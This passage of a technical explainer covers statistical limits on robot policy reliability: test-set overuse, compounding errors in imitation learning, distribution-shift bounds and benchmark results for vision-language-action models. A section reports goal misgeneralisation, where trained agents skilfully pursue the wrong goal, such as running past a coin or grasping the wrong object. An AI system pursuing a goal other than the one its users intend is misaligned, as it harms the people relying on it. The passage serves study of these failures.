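|---|---|---|
| Runs that fail | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |
| Failures that chip a plate (€10) | All | 99 in 100 |
| Failures that scald a person (€100,000) | None | 1 in 100 |
| Average harm per run | €0.10 | €10.10 |

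No bound on the failure rate can distinguish the two policies. Testing probably wouldn't distinguish them either, because Policy B has a 90% chance of completing 1,000 runs without scalding anyone.

The manufacturer can instead bound the average harm per run, because the theorems work for any measure of harm between 0 and 1. It could score a scald as 1 and a chipped plate as 0.0001. But after 1,000 runs without a scald, the true scald rate could still be 0.3%. If a scald costs €100,000, that is an average of €300 per run. Lowering this bound to €1 would take 300,000 runs without a scald. Someone must also decide how many chipped plates are as bad as one scald, and a household may disagree with the number chosen.

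The manufacturer can avoid that decision by bounding each kind of harm separately, much as Waymo publishes one rate for crashes with any injury (0.67 per million miles) and another for serious ones (0.01). Adding categories loosens each limit only slightly. By the union bound, four limits all hold together with 95% confidence if each holds with 98.75% confidence, which raises the limit after 1,000 clean runs from 0.3% to 0.44%. The rarity of the worst harm adds far more testing. Supporting a limit of one scald in 10,000 runs takes 30,000 runs without a scald, whether or not the robot chips plates during them.

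This answers the objection in principle, because the mathematics allows a manufacturer to weight errors differently, but in practice the manufacturer has the least data on the harms that matter most.

### Why a test set wears out

The 3/n rule applies only if the manufacturer finalizes the policy before the test. Suppose instead that version 1 breaks a glass, the engineers retrain it, and they test version 2 in the same 1,000 kitchens. They repeat this until a version has no failures or they have tested ten versions.

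How much this weakens the guarantee depends on what the engineers learn from each test. If they learn only that there was at least one failure, the test kitchens can't influence the content of the next version. The union bound then covers ten candidates and gives a limit of $(\ln 10+\ln 20)/1{,}000$, or 0.53%.

However, engineers normally want to know which kitchens caused trouble. There are $2^{1{,}000}$ possible lists of failed kitchens, and each list could lead to a different version 2. With that many candidates, the same formula gives a limit of 70% after one look and a vacuous limit after two. This is a worst case, since real engineers would react to many of the lists in the same way, but nobody can count the policies they might have produced. Marino and Tamburrini called overfitting to both training and test data "relatively common". The remedy is to keep a set of kitchens that nobody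 examines until the policy is final, and to replace that set after use.

Extending a test after a disappointing result causes a similar problem. A manufacturer might plan 299 runs to show with 95% confidence that a policy's failure rate is below 1%, then decide after one failure to continue to 473 runs, the number needed if exactly one fails. A policy that truly fails in 1% of runs would then have a 7.6% chance of passing, which exceeds the 5% allowed at that confidence level.

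### Robot tests with few trials or imperfect simulators

Real runs are slow, and someone has to reset the kitchen after each one. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) estimates that it takes about 100 real runs to report a single success rate to within ten percentage points. It also recommends writing down the success criteria before the first run, having someone who didn't write them score the results, and mixing the runs of different policies so that the scorer doesn't know which policy produced each run.

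*Sequential tests* account for repeated checks, so researchers can look at the results as they arrive and stop early. *Physical AI* describes one that compares two policies in 10 to 50 trials and needs up to 32% fewer trials than other methods. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) extends such tests to graded scores, such as the share of a task completed. Grades carry more information than a pass or a fail, and *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* reports a case in which 18 graded trials established a difference that would have taken 80 pass/fail trials. These methods help show which policy is better, but they don't reduce the number of runs needed to show that an injury is rare, because a score for how much of a table the robot cleared provides no evidence about how often it scalds someone.

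Simulation seems the obvious way to get millions of runs. Figure trained its humanoid's controller in 200,000 simulated environments at once, enough to complete three million simulated hours in 15 hours even at real-time speed. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) examines whether a few real runs can make a large simulated sample trustworthy. One method is to run the policy in the same kitchens in simulation and in reality, then measure the simulator's average error. Suppose the simulator predicts 96 successes in 100 kitchens and the real robot achieves 91. If the simulator then gives a success rate of 97% over 10,000 further kitchens, the corrected estimate is 92%, with a margin for the uncertainty of the correction. According to *Learning Dexterous Manipulation*, this pairing reduces the number of real trials needed by up to a quarter when simulated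 and real results agree closely, but gives no reduction when they are unrelated.

Testing in simulation also requires judging millions of runs, more than people could watch. In *No Free Checker*, a survey of about 150 ways of checking robot behaviour, Wan, Yue and colleagues (2026) found that the fewer resources and the less time a check takes, the less one can learn about the task from a good score. They also warn that when a neural network generates runs as video, the video may show success where the real robot would have failed, which makes the policy look better than it is.

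For rare injuries, the zero-failure rule also applies to the simulator. If simulation and reality agree in all 100 paired kitchens, they may still disagree in up to 3% of kitchens, and a person may get hurt in any of those. A million simulated runs without an injury do not lower that 3%. Without further assumptions about the simulator, the manufacturer would need about three million real runs for comparison to support a limit of one injury in a million runs, as many as it would have needed without a simulator.

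## How small errors grow as a robot acts

Comparing a policy with recordings is much easier than running it. The manufacturer's 1,000 demonstrations contain 100,000 decision steps, and software can quickly count the slips, meaning the steps where the policy would have chosen a different action from the demonstrator's. Suppose the slip rate is 1% per step in kitchens kept out of training. If slips are independent, the chance that a 100-step run contains at least one is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%.

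The recordings also don't show what happens after a mistake. Suppose the robot reaches a centimetre too far and knocks over a cup. If no demonstrator ever knocked over a cup, the camera image is now unlike anything in the data, and the 1% figure no longer applies. Ross and Bagnell (2010) explained in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* that the i.i.d. assumption fails in imitation learning because a learned policy influences its later inputs. A prediction bound still holds for the states that demonstrators reach, but it doesn't cover new states that result from the robot's own mistakes.

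### From slips to failed runs

Let $\varepsilon$ be the slip rate in states that the demonstrators reach, let $H$ be the horizon, and let each step cost between 0 and 1. Ross and Bagnell showed that a cloned policy costs at most $\varepsilon H^2$ more per run than the demonstrator. Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning*, give a short informal version of the argument:

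1. Until its first slip, the robot does what the demonstrator would have done, at the same cost.
2. The first slip comes at step $t$ with probability $\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)^{t-1}$, which is at most $\varepsilon$.
3. In the worst case the robot never recovers, and each of the $H-t+1$ steps from then on costs 1 more than it should.

Adding up the steps gives

$$\text{extra cost}\;\le\;\sum_{t=1}^{H}\varepsilon\,(H-t+1)\;=\;\varepsilon\,\frac{H(H+1)}{2}\;\le\;\varepsilon H^2.$$

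With a slip rate of 0.1% and 100 steps, the bound $\varepsilon H^2$ is 10 lost steps per run. A classifier with the same error rate would average only 0.1 mistakes on 100 unrelated pictures. Doubling the length of the task quadruples the bound. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, note that in some tasks the number of lost steps actually grows with the square of the task's length.

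The bound is smaller for a failure rate, which counts runs instead of steps. A cloned policy must slip at least once to fail where the demonstrator would have succeeded, so its failure rate exceeds the demonstrator's by at most $\varepsilon H$. To keep the difference below one percentage point over 100 steps, the robot may slip at most once in 10,000 steps. If it receives 15,000 target positions in a five-minute task, it may slip at most once in 1.5 million steps.

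### Asking the expert about the robot's own mistakes

Ross and colleagues proposed collecting data in the states that the robot actually reaches. Their method is called *DAgger*, short for dataset aggregation:

1. Train a policy on the expert's demonstrations.
2. Run the policy and record the states it reaches. The expert may take some of the steps in early rounds, when the policy is still poor.
3. Ask the expert what the right action would have been in each of those states, and add the answers to the data.
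4. Retrain on all the data so far and repeat. At the end, keep the policy that performs best in validation.

When the robot knocks over a cup, the expert's answers show it how to set the cup upright. Ross and colleagues found that DAgger outperformed earlier methods at steering a car in a racing game and at playing Super Mario Bros.

For DAgger, the bound on the extra cost is $u\varepsilon H$, where $\varepsilon$ is the slip rate in states that the policy itself reaches and $u$ is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over right after it. The proof compares a run in which the expert takes over after $t$ steps with one in which the expert takes over a step later. The later takeover gives the policy one more action, which adds at most $u$, and only if it is a slip. Summing these differences over all $H$ steps gives the bound.

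The benefit therefore depends on whether an expert could repair the mistake. If the robot grips a plate off-centre, an expert might need three steps to correct the grip. With $u=3$ and a slip rate of 0.1%, the bound falls from 10 lost steps to 0.3, provided the policy keeps its slip rate that low across the wider range of states. But if the robot shatters a wine glass, no expert can repair it. If every later step then counts as lost, $u$ can be as large as $H$, and the bound is quadratic again.

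Rajaraman and colleagues proved that in the worst case no method avoids quadratic growth. They consider tasks with $|\mathcal S|$ separate states, where knowing the right action in one state gives no information about the right action in any other. For any learner that sees $N$ runs, there is a task in which its expected extra cost is at least a constant times $|\mathcal S|H^2/N$. This holds even if the learner can question the expert as it acts, so DAgger has no advantage over behaviour cloning in the worst case. The reason is similar to that for the no-free-lunch theorems. In a state the learner has never visited, it knows neither what the expert would do nor where each action leads. They also show that a learner that does know where actions lead, for example from an exact simulator, can reduce the growth from $H^2$ to at most $H^{3/2}$.

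### A loss function that removes the horizon

Foster, Block and Misra (2024) showed in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* that cloning can do much better than the quadratic bound suggests. They analysed training with the *logarithmic loss*, the negative logarithm of the probability that a policy gives to each recorded action. Minimising this loss makes the recorded actions as probable as possible, and Black and colleagues trained π0.5 this way. The logarithms for a demonstration's actions add up to the logarithm of their combined probability, so the loss in effect treats each demonstration as one example.

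In the simplest case, the demonstrator and the candidate policies are all deterministic, meaning that each always takes the same action in a given state, and one candidate is the demonstrator's own rule. A candidate that contradicts even one recorded action gives that action a probability of zero, so the loss excludes that candidate. Every remaining candidate matches all 1,000 demonstrations, so the finite-class bound for a perfect record applies to whole runs. With 1,000 candidates and 95% confidence, the selected policy departs from the demonstrator in at most about 1% of new runs, whether a run has 100 steps or 15,000.

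In general, the growth depends on how one counts the cost and on whether the policy uses the same rule at every step. For a demonstrator who always acts the same way in the same state, Foster and colleagues obtained these bounds for a given number of demonstrations:

| | Same rule at every step | Separate rule for each step |
|---|---|---|
| Total cost of a run at most 1 | No growth with $H$ | Proportional to $H$ |
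| Cost of up to 1 per step | Proportional to $H$ | Proportional to $H^2$ |

Separate rules make the growth worse because the learner has to learn $H$ rules from the same demonstrations. Foster and colleagues tested the prediction on a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, and the gap between the policy and its expert did not grow as the runs got longer. They also proved that without further assumptions about the hypothesis class, questioning the expert cannot improve on this kind of cloning in the worst case. They still think questioning the expert probably helps in practice, and that existing theoretical assumptions are often too coarse to explain why.

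A manufacturer would have trouble meeting the theorem's conditions. The hypothesis class must be small relative to the number of demonstrations, so the bound is again vacuous for a large network trained from scratch. People also don't always clear a table the same way, and Foster and colleagues proved that quadratic growth in per-step costs can be unavoidable when demonstrators vary their actions.

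### When actions are continuous

All these bounds count any difference between the policy's action and the demonstrator's as a slip. This makes sense for a finite list of actions, such as the buttons of a game, but a robot arm can move by any distance. If it moves 10.01 centimetres where the demonstrator moved 10, that counts as a slip. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) describes a simple problem in which the average error falls in proportion to the number of examples, yet the learner almost never matches the right answer exactly. The slip rate is then 100%, and any bound based on it guarantees nothing. Engineers could round all movements to a grid to get exact matches, but the rounding errors can also grow during a run.

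With continuous actions, the important question is therefore what happens to a small error from one step to the next:

| Change at each step | Error after 10 steps | After 50 steps | After 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| An initial 1 mm error shrinks by 10% | 0.35 mm | 0.005 mm | Almost zero |
| The robot adds a new 1 mm error | 1 cm | 5 cm | 10 cm |
| An initial 1 mm error grows by 5% | 1.6 mm | 1.1 cm | 13 cm |
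| An initial 1 mm error grows by 10% | 2.6 mm | 12 cm | 13.8 m |

A real arm would hit something long before its error reached 13.8 metres. With 10% growth, the initial error would have to be less than a thousandth of a millimetre to keep the final error below 1 centimetre.

One might expect this kind of growth only in an unstable system, such as a broom balanced on a fingertip. Simchowitz and colleagues proved that it can also happen in *stable* systems, where the effect of any disturbance fades exponentially. They required the system to be stable both by itself and under the expert's control, and the expert to be smooth and deterministic. Even so, they constructed tasks in which the expected error during a run is at least

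$$C\cdot\min\left\{1.05^{H}\,\varepsilon_n,\;\frac{1}{ML^2}\right\}.$$

Here $\varepsilon_n$ is, up to a constant, the error that a good learner can achieve on the expert's own states after $n$ demonstrations. $L$ limits how steeply the policy's action changes with the state, $M$ limits how quickly that slope changes, and $C$ depends on neither $H$ nor $n$. When $H = 100$, $1.05^H$ is about 131. If the error on the expert's states falls in proportion to $1/n$, offsetting 100 extra steps takes about 131 times as many demonstrations.

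The result covers every method that learns only from demonstrations, even if it is also given the penalty for each action. It applies if the resulting policy is smooth and has no memory, and either is deterministic or adds the same kind of random noise in every state.

For unstable systems, Simchowitz and colleagues proved a stronger result without any restriction on the policy. The factor is now $2^H$, up to a fixed cap on the error, so no method that only watches the expert can avoid exponential growth in every such task. For 100 steps, the theorem requires a state of at least 43 numbers, and the positions and speeds of an arm and a few dishes would easily exceed that. Both theorems are worst-case results, which show that such tasks exist but don't establish whether clearing a table is one of them.

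### Two systems that look the same in the data

Someone who has only watched a driver reverse in a perfectly straight line hasn't seen which way to turn the wheel when the vehicle swings off course. They can't work it out from what they saw, because a car with a trailer needs the opposite correction from a car without one.

Simchowitz and colleagues' proof for stable systems uses two such systems, each with its own expert. The state has two coordinates. Near the point where the systems come to rest, the demonstrations vary only the second coordinate and look identical for both systems. They don't show how either expert would correct a deviation in the first coordinate.

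Both systems return to rest if left alone. But to match the data, the learner must copy the experts' response to the second coordinate, and this response cancels a link between the coordinates that had helped to keep system 1 stable. With one choice of the numbers in the construction, each step then multiplies a deviation in the first coordinate by

- $1.5+a$ in system 1, and
- $-0.875+a$ in system 2,

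where $a$ is the strength of the learner's own reaction to the deviation. The first expert uses $a=-1.5$ and the second $a=0.875$, so each removes the deviation in one step. If the learner copies the first expert but is in system 2, each step multiplies the deviation by $-2.375$. The two multipliers always differ by 2.375, so at least one of them has a size of 1.19 or more, whatever $a$ is. The best compromise still lets the deviation grow by 19% per step.

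The initial deviation comes from another region of the task, where the expert follows a complicated curve that the learner can only approximate. If the learner could identify which system it was in, it could choose the right $a$ and keep the deviation from growing.

In simulations of such a task, ordinary cloning got better at predicting held-out expert actions as training went on, but its error in actual runs increased. Random movements did better than the learned policies because the system was stable by itself. A manufacturer that checked only the prediction error would have thought the policy was improving.

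### Remedies and their conditions

With *action chunking*, the robot plans several movements from one observation and carries them all out before it uses another. In the two-system example, the deviation grew because the robot reacted wrongly to it at every step. If the robot doesn't react during a chunk, a stable system has time to reduce the deviation. Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues proved in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) that once the chunks exceed a fairly short length, the error in a run is at most a constant multiple of the error on the demonstrations, whatever the horizon.

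The proof requires the system to be stable without feedback and the learned policy to be stable in the model of the system that the policy implicitly relies on. The robot must also execute the chunk of actions, not only predict it. In a simulated tool-hanging task, executing slightly longer chunks greatly improved the success rate, and mattered more than training the policy to predict longer sequences. Chunking performed very badly for a simulated running robot, which isn't stable without feedback.

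Many robot arms can meet the stability condition because a fast low-level controller moves the gripper to whatever position the policy requests. However, that controller doesn't steady a glass rolling across the table. During a chunk, the policy also can't respond to a hand reaching for the same glass.

Zhang and colleagues also studied adding noise to demonstrations. While the expert controls the robot, software adds a small random push to each movement but records the movement the expert intended. The robot drifts slightly off course, so the data include the expert's corrections. The pushes move the robot furthest in the directions where errors grow fastest, so the data cover those directions most heavily.

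If half the demonstrations have pushes and half do not, the error in a run is at most the error on the demonstrations times a factor proportional to the horizon, even for systems that are unstable without control. This is consistent with Simchowitz and colleagues' theorem because the demonstrations now include more than the expert's normal behaviour. The bound requires that the expert's control is stable and that the system and the policies respond smoothly to small changes. Touching a plate may violate the smoothness condition because the force on the gripper changes abruptly. Zhang and colleagues also warn that random pushes may be undesirable in very dexterous tasks.

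On the simulated running robot, this method performed about as well as DAgger without running a half-trained policy. When the software recorded the pushed movements instead of the intended ones, performance collapsed. Simchowitz and colleagues proved a similar result for demonstrations that already cover a wide enough region around the expert's usual path. Recording demonstrations in more kitchens doesn't necessarily provide this coverage, because skilled demonstrators may make few mistakes in any of them.

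**Non-smooth or multi-modal policies.** Suppose that each step multiplies a deviation by either 1.1 or −1.1, and the robot doesn't know which. A smooth deterministic policy without memory can't reliably correct this, but Simchowitz and colleagues describe several policies that can:

- A policy can alternate between the two possible corrections. If the first is wrong, a 1 mm deviation becomes 2.2 mm, and the second correction then removes it.
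- A policy with memory can compare its last movement with the result, work out the sign and apply the right correction.
- A non-smooth policy can switch between the corrections according to the size of the deviation.
- A random policy can toss a coin at each step. After ten steps, only one run in 1,024 is still off course, but by then its deviation is about 2.7 metres.

The coin-tossing policy nearly always works, but its rare failures are severe, and a few hundred test runs would probably miss them. Simchowitz and colleagues also tested *diffusion policies*, which produce each movement by gradually removing noise from a random one. These policies are multi-modal: they can represent several distinct actions for the same situation. They did better than ordinary cloning, and chunking improved them further. The researchers call this evidence preliminary, and they prove that for unstable systems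 no choice of policy is enough in general.

### What it costs to judge whole runs

A manufacturer can avoid these problems by counting failures in complete runs of the finished policy. If the robot slips at step 12, drifts off course and breaks a glass at step 80, the run counts as one failure, so the count includes the effect of any growth in the error. PAC-Bayes control works this way, so it needs no assumption about stability, smoothness or how closely the policy copies its demonstrators.

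Demonstrations cannot replace these runs. At five minutes each, the roughly 300 failure-free runs needed to support a claim that the failure rate is below 1 in 100 would take 25 hours. Simulated runs are faster, but *Error Bounds of Imitating Policies and Environments* (Xu, Li and Yu, 2020) explains that a simulator trained to predict one step at a time has the same problem of compounding errors as a cloned policy.

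Training on the robot's own runs can take far longer than using them for a test. With a few runs per round, Ross and colleagues' guarantee for DAgger requires a number of rounds proportional to $H^2\ln(1/\delta)$, even when the expert can correct any mistake quickly. If the constant of proportionality were 1, a 100-step task at 95% confidence would take about 30,000 rounds. At one five-minute run per round, the robot would run continuously for 104 days, often with a policy that still makes mistakes. Ross and colleagues suggest that a more refined analysis might reduce the requirement to roughly $H\ln(1/\delta)$, or about 300 rounds.

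Whole-run tests cover drift that the robot causes itself, but only in runs of the length tested. A policy that passes 300 tests of 100 steps may still fail regularly in runs of 200 steps, because an error that grows by 10% per step becomes almost 14,000 times larger over the second 100 steps. The operating domain should therefore include the maximum task length that the guarantee covers.

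## When deployment conditions differ from training conditions

Besides task length, the tables, crockery and lighting may differ between a manufacturer's tests and its customers' homes. These differences are all forms of distribution shift. The manufacturer can correct for some shifts with the data it already has, but those data don't help with others.

### Three kinds of change

Customers may have the same kinds of kitchen as those used in training, but in different proportions. Suppose one training kitchen in ten is dimly lit, and the policy fails in 32% of dim kitchens and 2% of bright ones, so its overall failure rate is 5%. If half of the customers' kitchens are dim, the rate rises to 17%. The manufacturer can calculate this before selling any robots if it knows what share of customers have dim kitchens. Statisticians call the method *importance weighting*. Each run in a dim kitchen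 counts five times, because dim kitchens are five times as common among customers as in training, and each run in a bright kitchen counts five-ninths. The new estimate is less precise than the original because the failure rate for half of all customers is based on only about 100 of the 1,000 runs.

Familiar inputs may also call for different actions. Suppose all the wine glasses in the training kitchens were plastic, but customers own ones made of glass that look identical on camera. The robot uses the grip that suited plastic and cracks the glass. Comparing images can't reveal this change, however many the manufacturer collects. Learning theorists call a change in the right answers *concept shift*, and a change in only the frequencies of the inputs *covariate shift*.

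A customer's kitchen may also be of a kind that is missing from the data. Suppose no training kitchen had a folding table, which tips when the arm leans on it. Importance weighting can't help because there are no runs with folding tables to give extra weight to. The manufacturer may have missed folding tables because of how it recruited households, or by bad luck. A kind of kitchen that makes up 0.3% of the training distribution has a 5% chance of not appearing in 1,000 draws.

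### The simplest transfer bound

Write $D$ for the training distribution and $D'$ for the deployment distribution. The *total variation distance* between them is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any set $A$ of kitchens:

$$\mathrm{TV}(D,D')=\max_A\,|D(A)-D'(A)|.$$

The kitchens in which a policy fails form one such set, so the move from $D$ to $D'$ can't raise its probability by more than this distance. Therefore

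$$R_{D'}(\pi)\le R_D(\pi)+\mathrm{TV}(D,D').$$

Suppose the policy fails in 5% of training kitchens, one customer in five has a folding table, and the other customers' kitchens follow the training distribution. The distance between the two distributions is 0.2, so the failure rate among customers is at most 25%. If the robot failed at every folding table, its failure rate would be 20% plus four-fifths of 5%, or 24%, so the bound is close to the real worst case.

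For the dim kitchens, the bound is much looser. The distance is 0.4, which gives a limit of 45%, but the actual rate is 17%. The bound does not use what the manufacturer knows about where its policy fails.

The 5% must also be a proved limit, not just an observed rate. With the 7.6% limit calculated earlier from 1,000 fresh test kitchens, the limit with folding tables becomes 27.6%.

The distance is harder to establish. The training kitchens don't show how many customers own folding tables, and a customer survey could ask only about features the manufacturer has thought of. Directly comparing a sample of customers' kitchens with the training kitchens doesn't work either. No two kitchens are exactly alike, so the two samples would have no kitchen in common, and a naive comparison would put the distance at its maximum of 1 even if both samples came from the same distribution.

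### Measuring only the differences that matter

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A Theory of Learning from Different Domains*, replaced total variation with a distance that ignores differences irrelevant to the hypothesis class. Their theorem concerns rules that give one of two answers to each input, such as "lift" or "leave" for each object. In a slightly simplified notation, every rule $h$ in a class $H$ satisfies

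$$R_{D'}(h)\le R_D(h)+\Delta_H(D,D')+\lambda.$$

- $R_D(h)$ is the rule's error rate on objects from training kitchens, and $R_{D'}(h)$ its error rate on customers' objects.
- $\Delta_H(D,D')$ compares how often two rules in the class disagree with each other in training and in deployment. It is the largest change in that frequency for any pair of rules.
- $\lambda$ is the lowest total that any single rule in the class can achieve when one adds its training error to its deployment error.

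The proof is short. Let $h^*$ be the rule that achieves $\lambda$.

1. On a customer's object, $h$ can be wrong only if $h^*$ is wrong or the two rules disagree.
2. They disagree on customers' objects at most $\Delta_H$ more often than on training objects.
3. On a training object, they can disagree only if at least one of them is wrong.

Adding up these chances gives the bound. If $h$ is wrong on 2% of training objects, $\Delta_H$ is 10 percentage points, and the best single rule is wrong on 1% of training objects and 2% of customers' objects, then $h$ is wrong on at most 2 + 10 + (1 + 2) = 15% of customers' objects.

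The manufacturer can estimate $R_D(h)$ from its labelled data. To estimate $\Delta_H$ it needs pictures from customers' homes, but these don't need labels because the estimate depends only on where rules disagree. For a large neural network this estimate is useless, because a class that can fit random labels probably contains two rules that agree on every training picture collected and disagree on every customer picture. The estimate of $\Delta_H$ is then 1, which makes the bound vacuous.

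Nobody can measure $\lambda$ before deployment, because it depends on the correct answers in customers' homes. In the example of the real wine glasses, the pictures haven't changed, so $\Delta_H$ is zero. But if the correct answer has changed for a tenth of the pictures, every rule must be wrong about each of those pictures in one setting or the other, so $\lambda$ is at least 10%.

### Two impossibility theorems

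*Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Lu and colleagues, 2010) showed that a better learning method does not remove the need for these terms. It considered learners that receive labelled examples from training and unlabelled examples from deployment, and three assumptions that might help: that the inputs look similar to the class (a small $\Delta_H$), that some rule in the class does well in both settings (a small $\lambda$), and that the right answer for each input stays the same (covariate shift). If either of the first two assumptions is dropped, the remaining two do not guarantee success.

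Suppose customers' tables hold only full wine glasses, which never appeared in training. In one possible world the robot should lift them all, and in another it should leave them all. The learner's class of rules may contain a perfect rule for each world, and the right answer for every familiar object is the same as in training. But the learner gets the same labelled and unlabelled examples in both worlds, so it gives the same answers in both, and at least half of those answers are wrong in one of the worlds.

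To see the role of $\lambda$, suppose the rules in the class depend only on an object's height. The robot trains on tumblers, which it should lift, and the customers' objects are candles of the same heights. No rule in the class can tell the two groups apart, so $\Delta_H$ is zero, but the training examples don't show whether the robot should lift candles. If it should leave them, any height rule that is right about tumblers is wrong about candles, so $\lambda$ is large.

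Both arguments resemble the no-free-lunch theorems and, like them, describe worst cases. But they show that the missing information is correct answers from deployment. The manufacturer could get these by testing the finished policy in kitchens chosen at random from its customer list. The zero-failure rule would then apply directly to the deployment distribution, and the manufacturer would not need a transfer bound.

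### Training for a range of shifts

If the manufacturer can't test among its customers first, it can prepare for a range of possible deployment distributions. *Distributionally robust* training looks for the policy with the lowest value of

$$\max_{D'\,:\,d(D',D)\le B}R_{D'}(\pi),$$

which is the policy's failure rate under the worst distribution within a distance $B$ of the training distribution.

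Majumdar and colleagues added this to PAC-Bayes control, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence $\mathrm{KL}(D'\,\|\,D)$ as the distance. They first compute the ordinary upper limit $r$ on the failure rate under $D$, then find the highest rate $r'$ that satisfies $\mathrm{kl}(r'\,\|\,r)\le B$. With $B=0.0819$, the 12% limit from the earlier kitchen example becomes 27%.

They chose that value of $B$ for a simulated vehicle steering among cylinders. The training cylinders tended to be thin. In the test environments the average radius was 11 centimetres larger, a difference of 41% of the vehicle's own radius. The table gives collision rates in the test environments:

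| Training environments | 500 | 1,000 | 5,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust limit, trained on thin cylinders | 27.6% | 23.8% | 19.7% | 18.5% |
| Estimated actual rate of that policy | 8.1% | 8.0% | 8.2% | 8.0% |
| Ordinary limit, trained on the test distribution | 17.0% | 13.8% | 11.0% | 9.6% |

Five hundred environments from the deployment distribution gave a better guarantee than 10,000 from a different one. More data from that other distribution wouldn't eliminate the difference, because even if the vehicle's collision rate among thin cylinders were known exactly to be 5.6%, the permitted shift would still allow a collision rate of about 17% in deployment.

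Majumdar and colleagues could calculate $B$ because they had specified both distributions. For real kitchens, somebody has to choose $B$. Under their measure, a change from one dim kitchen in ten to one in two is a shift of 0.51, which could raise a 5% failure rate to 38%. A manufacturer that allowed for a shift of only 0.0819 could state a much lower maximum failure rate in its manual, but the guarantee would not cover this change. The manufacturer cannot tell from its 1,000 kitchens which value of $B$ is right.

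No finite $B$ covers the folding tables, because the Kullback–Leibler divergence is infinite whenever customers have a kind of kitchen that has zero probability in training. This form of robustness therefore protects only against changes in the proportions of kitchens that could have appeared in the training data.

A manufacturer can avoid choosing $B$ by listing groups of kitchens and training for the group with the highest failure rate. Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, found that this alone did not help large image and text classifiers. Such networks can fit every training example, so their training error is zero even in the worst group. The method improved the worst group's results on new examples when the researchers also restrained the training, for instance with a strong penalty on large weights. Someone must still name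 the groups and collect examples of each.

### When the skill survives and the goal does not

In unfamiliar conditions, a policy can remain skilful but do the wrong thing, which researchers call *goal misgeneralisation*. In the standard example, from *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained agents on CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. The agents were rewarded for reaching the coin, which in training was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it elsewhere, the agents still avoided the obstacles expertly, but they often ran past the coin to the end of the level.

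Agents had earned the same reward for getting the coin as for getting to the end in every training level, so the reward could not favour one goal over the other. When the researchers moved the coin in a small share of the training levels, the agents missed it less often. In another game, agents had to collect keys to open chests. They trained with few keys and many chests, and when the researchers gave them many keys and few chests instead, they collected many more keys than they could use.

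Later work suggests that such a network need not have a single goal. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini and colleagues (2023) studied an agent that had learned to find cheese in mazes where the cheese was always near the top right corner. In other mazes, it sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner, depending on the layout. They found parts of the network that tracked the cheese, and could partly redirect the agent by changing those parts.

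A robot that had learned to lift whatever stands on a mat would show goal misgeneralisation, because it would pick up the burning candle skilfully but in pursuit of the wrong goal. A robot that lost its skill in unfamiliar light might miss the candle altogether. A transfer bound does not distinguish between these two outcomes, and may not count either of them.

Vision-language-action models show something similar on LIBERO, a widely used set of simulated tabletop tasks. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) note in *LIBERO-PRO* that LIBERO's test tasks are its training tasks with barely visible changes to the objects' starting positions. They made larger changes. When they replaced a bottle of salad dressing with a tin of soup, the policy picked up the soup, though the instruction still named the dressing. When they removed the bottle, the gripper still closed where the bottle had been. Replacing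 the instruction with random letters barely changed the policy's movement.

Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-Plus*, changed the instruction to name a different object in the same scene. Success fell almost to zero, and in the recorded runs the policies still tended to go for the original object. One strong model did about as well as before on one group of tasks when it received no instruction.

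*Seeing to Act, Prompting to Specify* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) offers an explanation. A demonstration contains hundreds of pictures and movements but only one instruction. If the scene alone is enough to predict the movement, training gives the network little reason to use the words. This is plausible, and *APT* (2026), by the same team, found that it helps to first train the part of the network that produces movements without any instructions, and add the words later. On LIBERO-PRO tasks with swapped objects or changed targets, the team's best version succeeded in 27% of runs, compared with 11% for π0.5 and none for two older models. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026), which presents a successor benchmark, cautions that such failures do not by themselves prove that the policies have memorised their movements.

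### How current policies cope with shifts

Fei and colleagues measured shifts more systematically. They tested ten models while changing one of seven conditions at a time: the camera's viewpoint, the arm's starting pose, the wording of the instruction, the lighting, the background, noise in the images, and the layout of the objects. These are the success rates of three of the models:

| | OpenVLA | OpenVLA-OFT | π0 |
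|---|---|---|---|
| Original conditions | 76.5% | 97.1% | 94.2% |
| Camera viewpoint | 1.1% | 59.7% | 15.8% |
| Arm's starting pose | 4.1% | 37.2% | 6.6% |
| Wording | 26.8% | 81.5% | 61.0% |
| Lighting | 4.4% | 85.8% | 79.6% |
| Background | 25.3% | 92.4% | 78.5% |
| Image noise | 19.3% | 76.7% | 79.4% |
| Object layout | 31.6% | 77.1% | 70.4% |

OpenVLA-OFT and π0 perform almost equally well in the original conditions, but OpenVLA-OFT succeeds nearly four times as often when the camera is moved. Part of the reason may be a second camera on the robot's wrist, whose view of the gripper changes less. A version of OpenVLA-OFT without the wrist camera succeeded in only 16.8% of runs with a moved camera.

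These results are a year old, and newer models do better. *ΔWAM* (2026) describes a model that learns to predict how a scene will change as well as how to act, and reports 87.8% success over all the LIBERO-Plus shifts and 98.2% in the original conditions. With changed starting poses, the model reached 96.2%, while none of Fei and colleagues' ten models had exceeded 50.3%. Moved cameras and large rearrangements of the objects remain difficult for it. *RoboSeed* (2026) tested another recent model on 10,030 LIBERO-Plus variants without additional training, and its success rate fell from 96.75% to 80.03%.

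*LIBERO-Pro2.0* made the test harder again, with 22 shifts that are in place before a run starts and 20 that occur during the run, such as an object that moves as the arm approaches. People checked that each of the 1,648 altered tasks was still possible. Seventeen policies had success rates between 63.8% and 98.5% in normal conditions. Shifts present from the start lowered these rates by 25.1 to 41.8 percentage points, and shifts during the run lowered them by 16.7 to 32.5.

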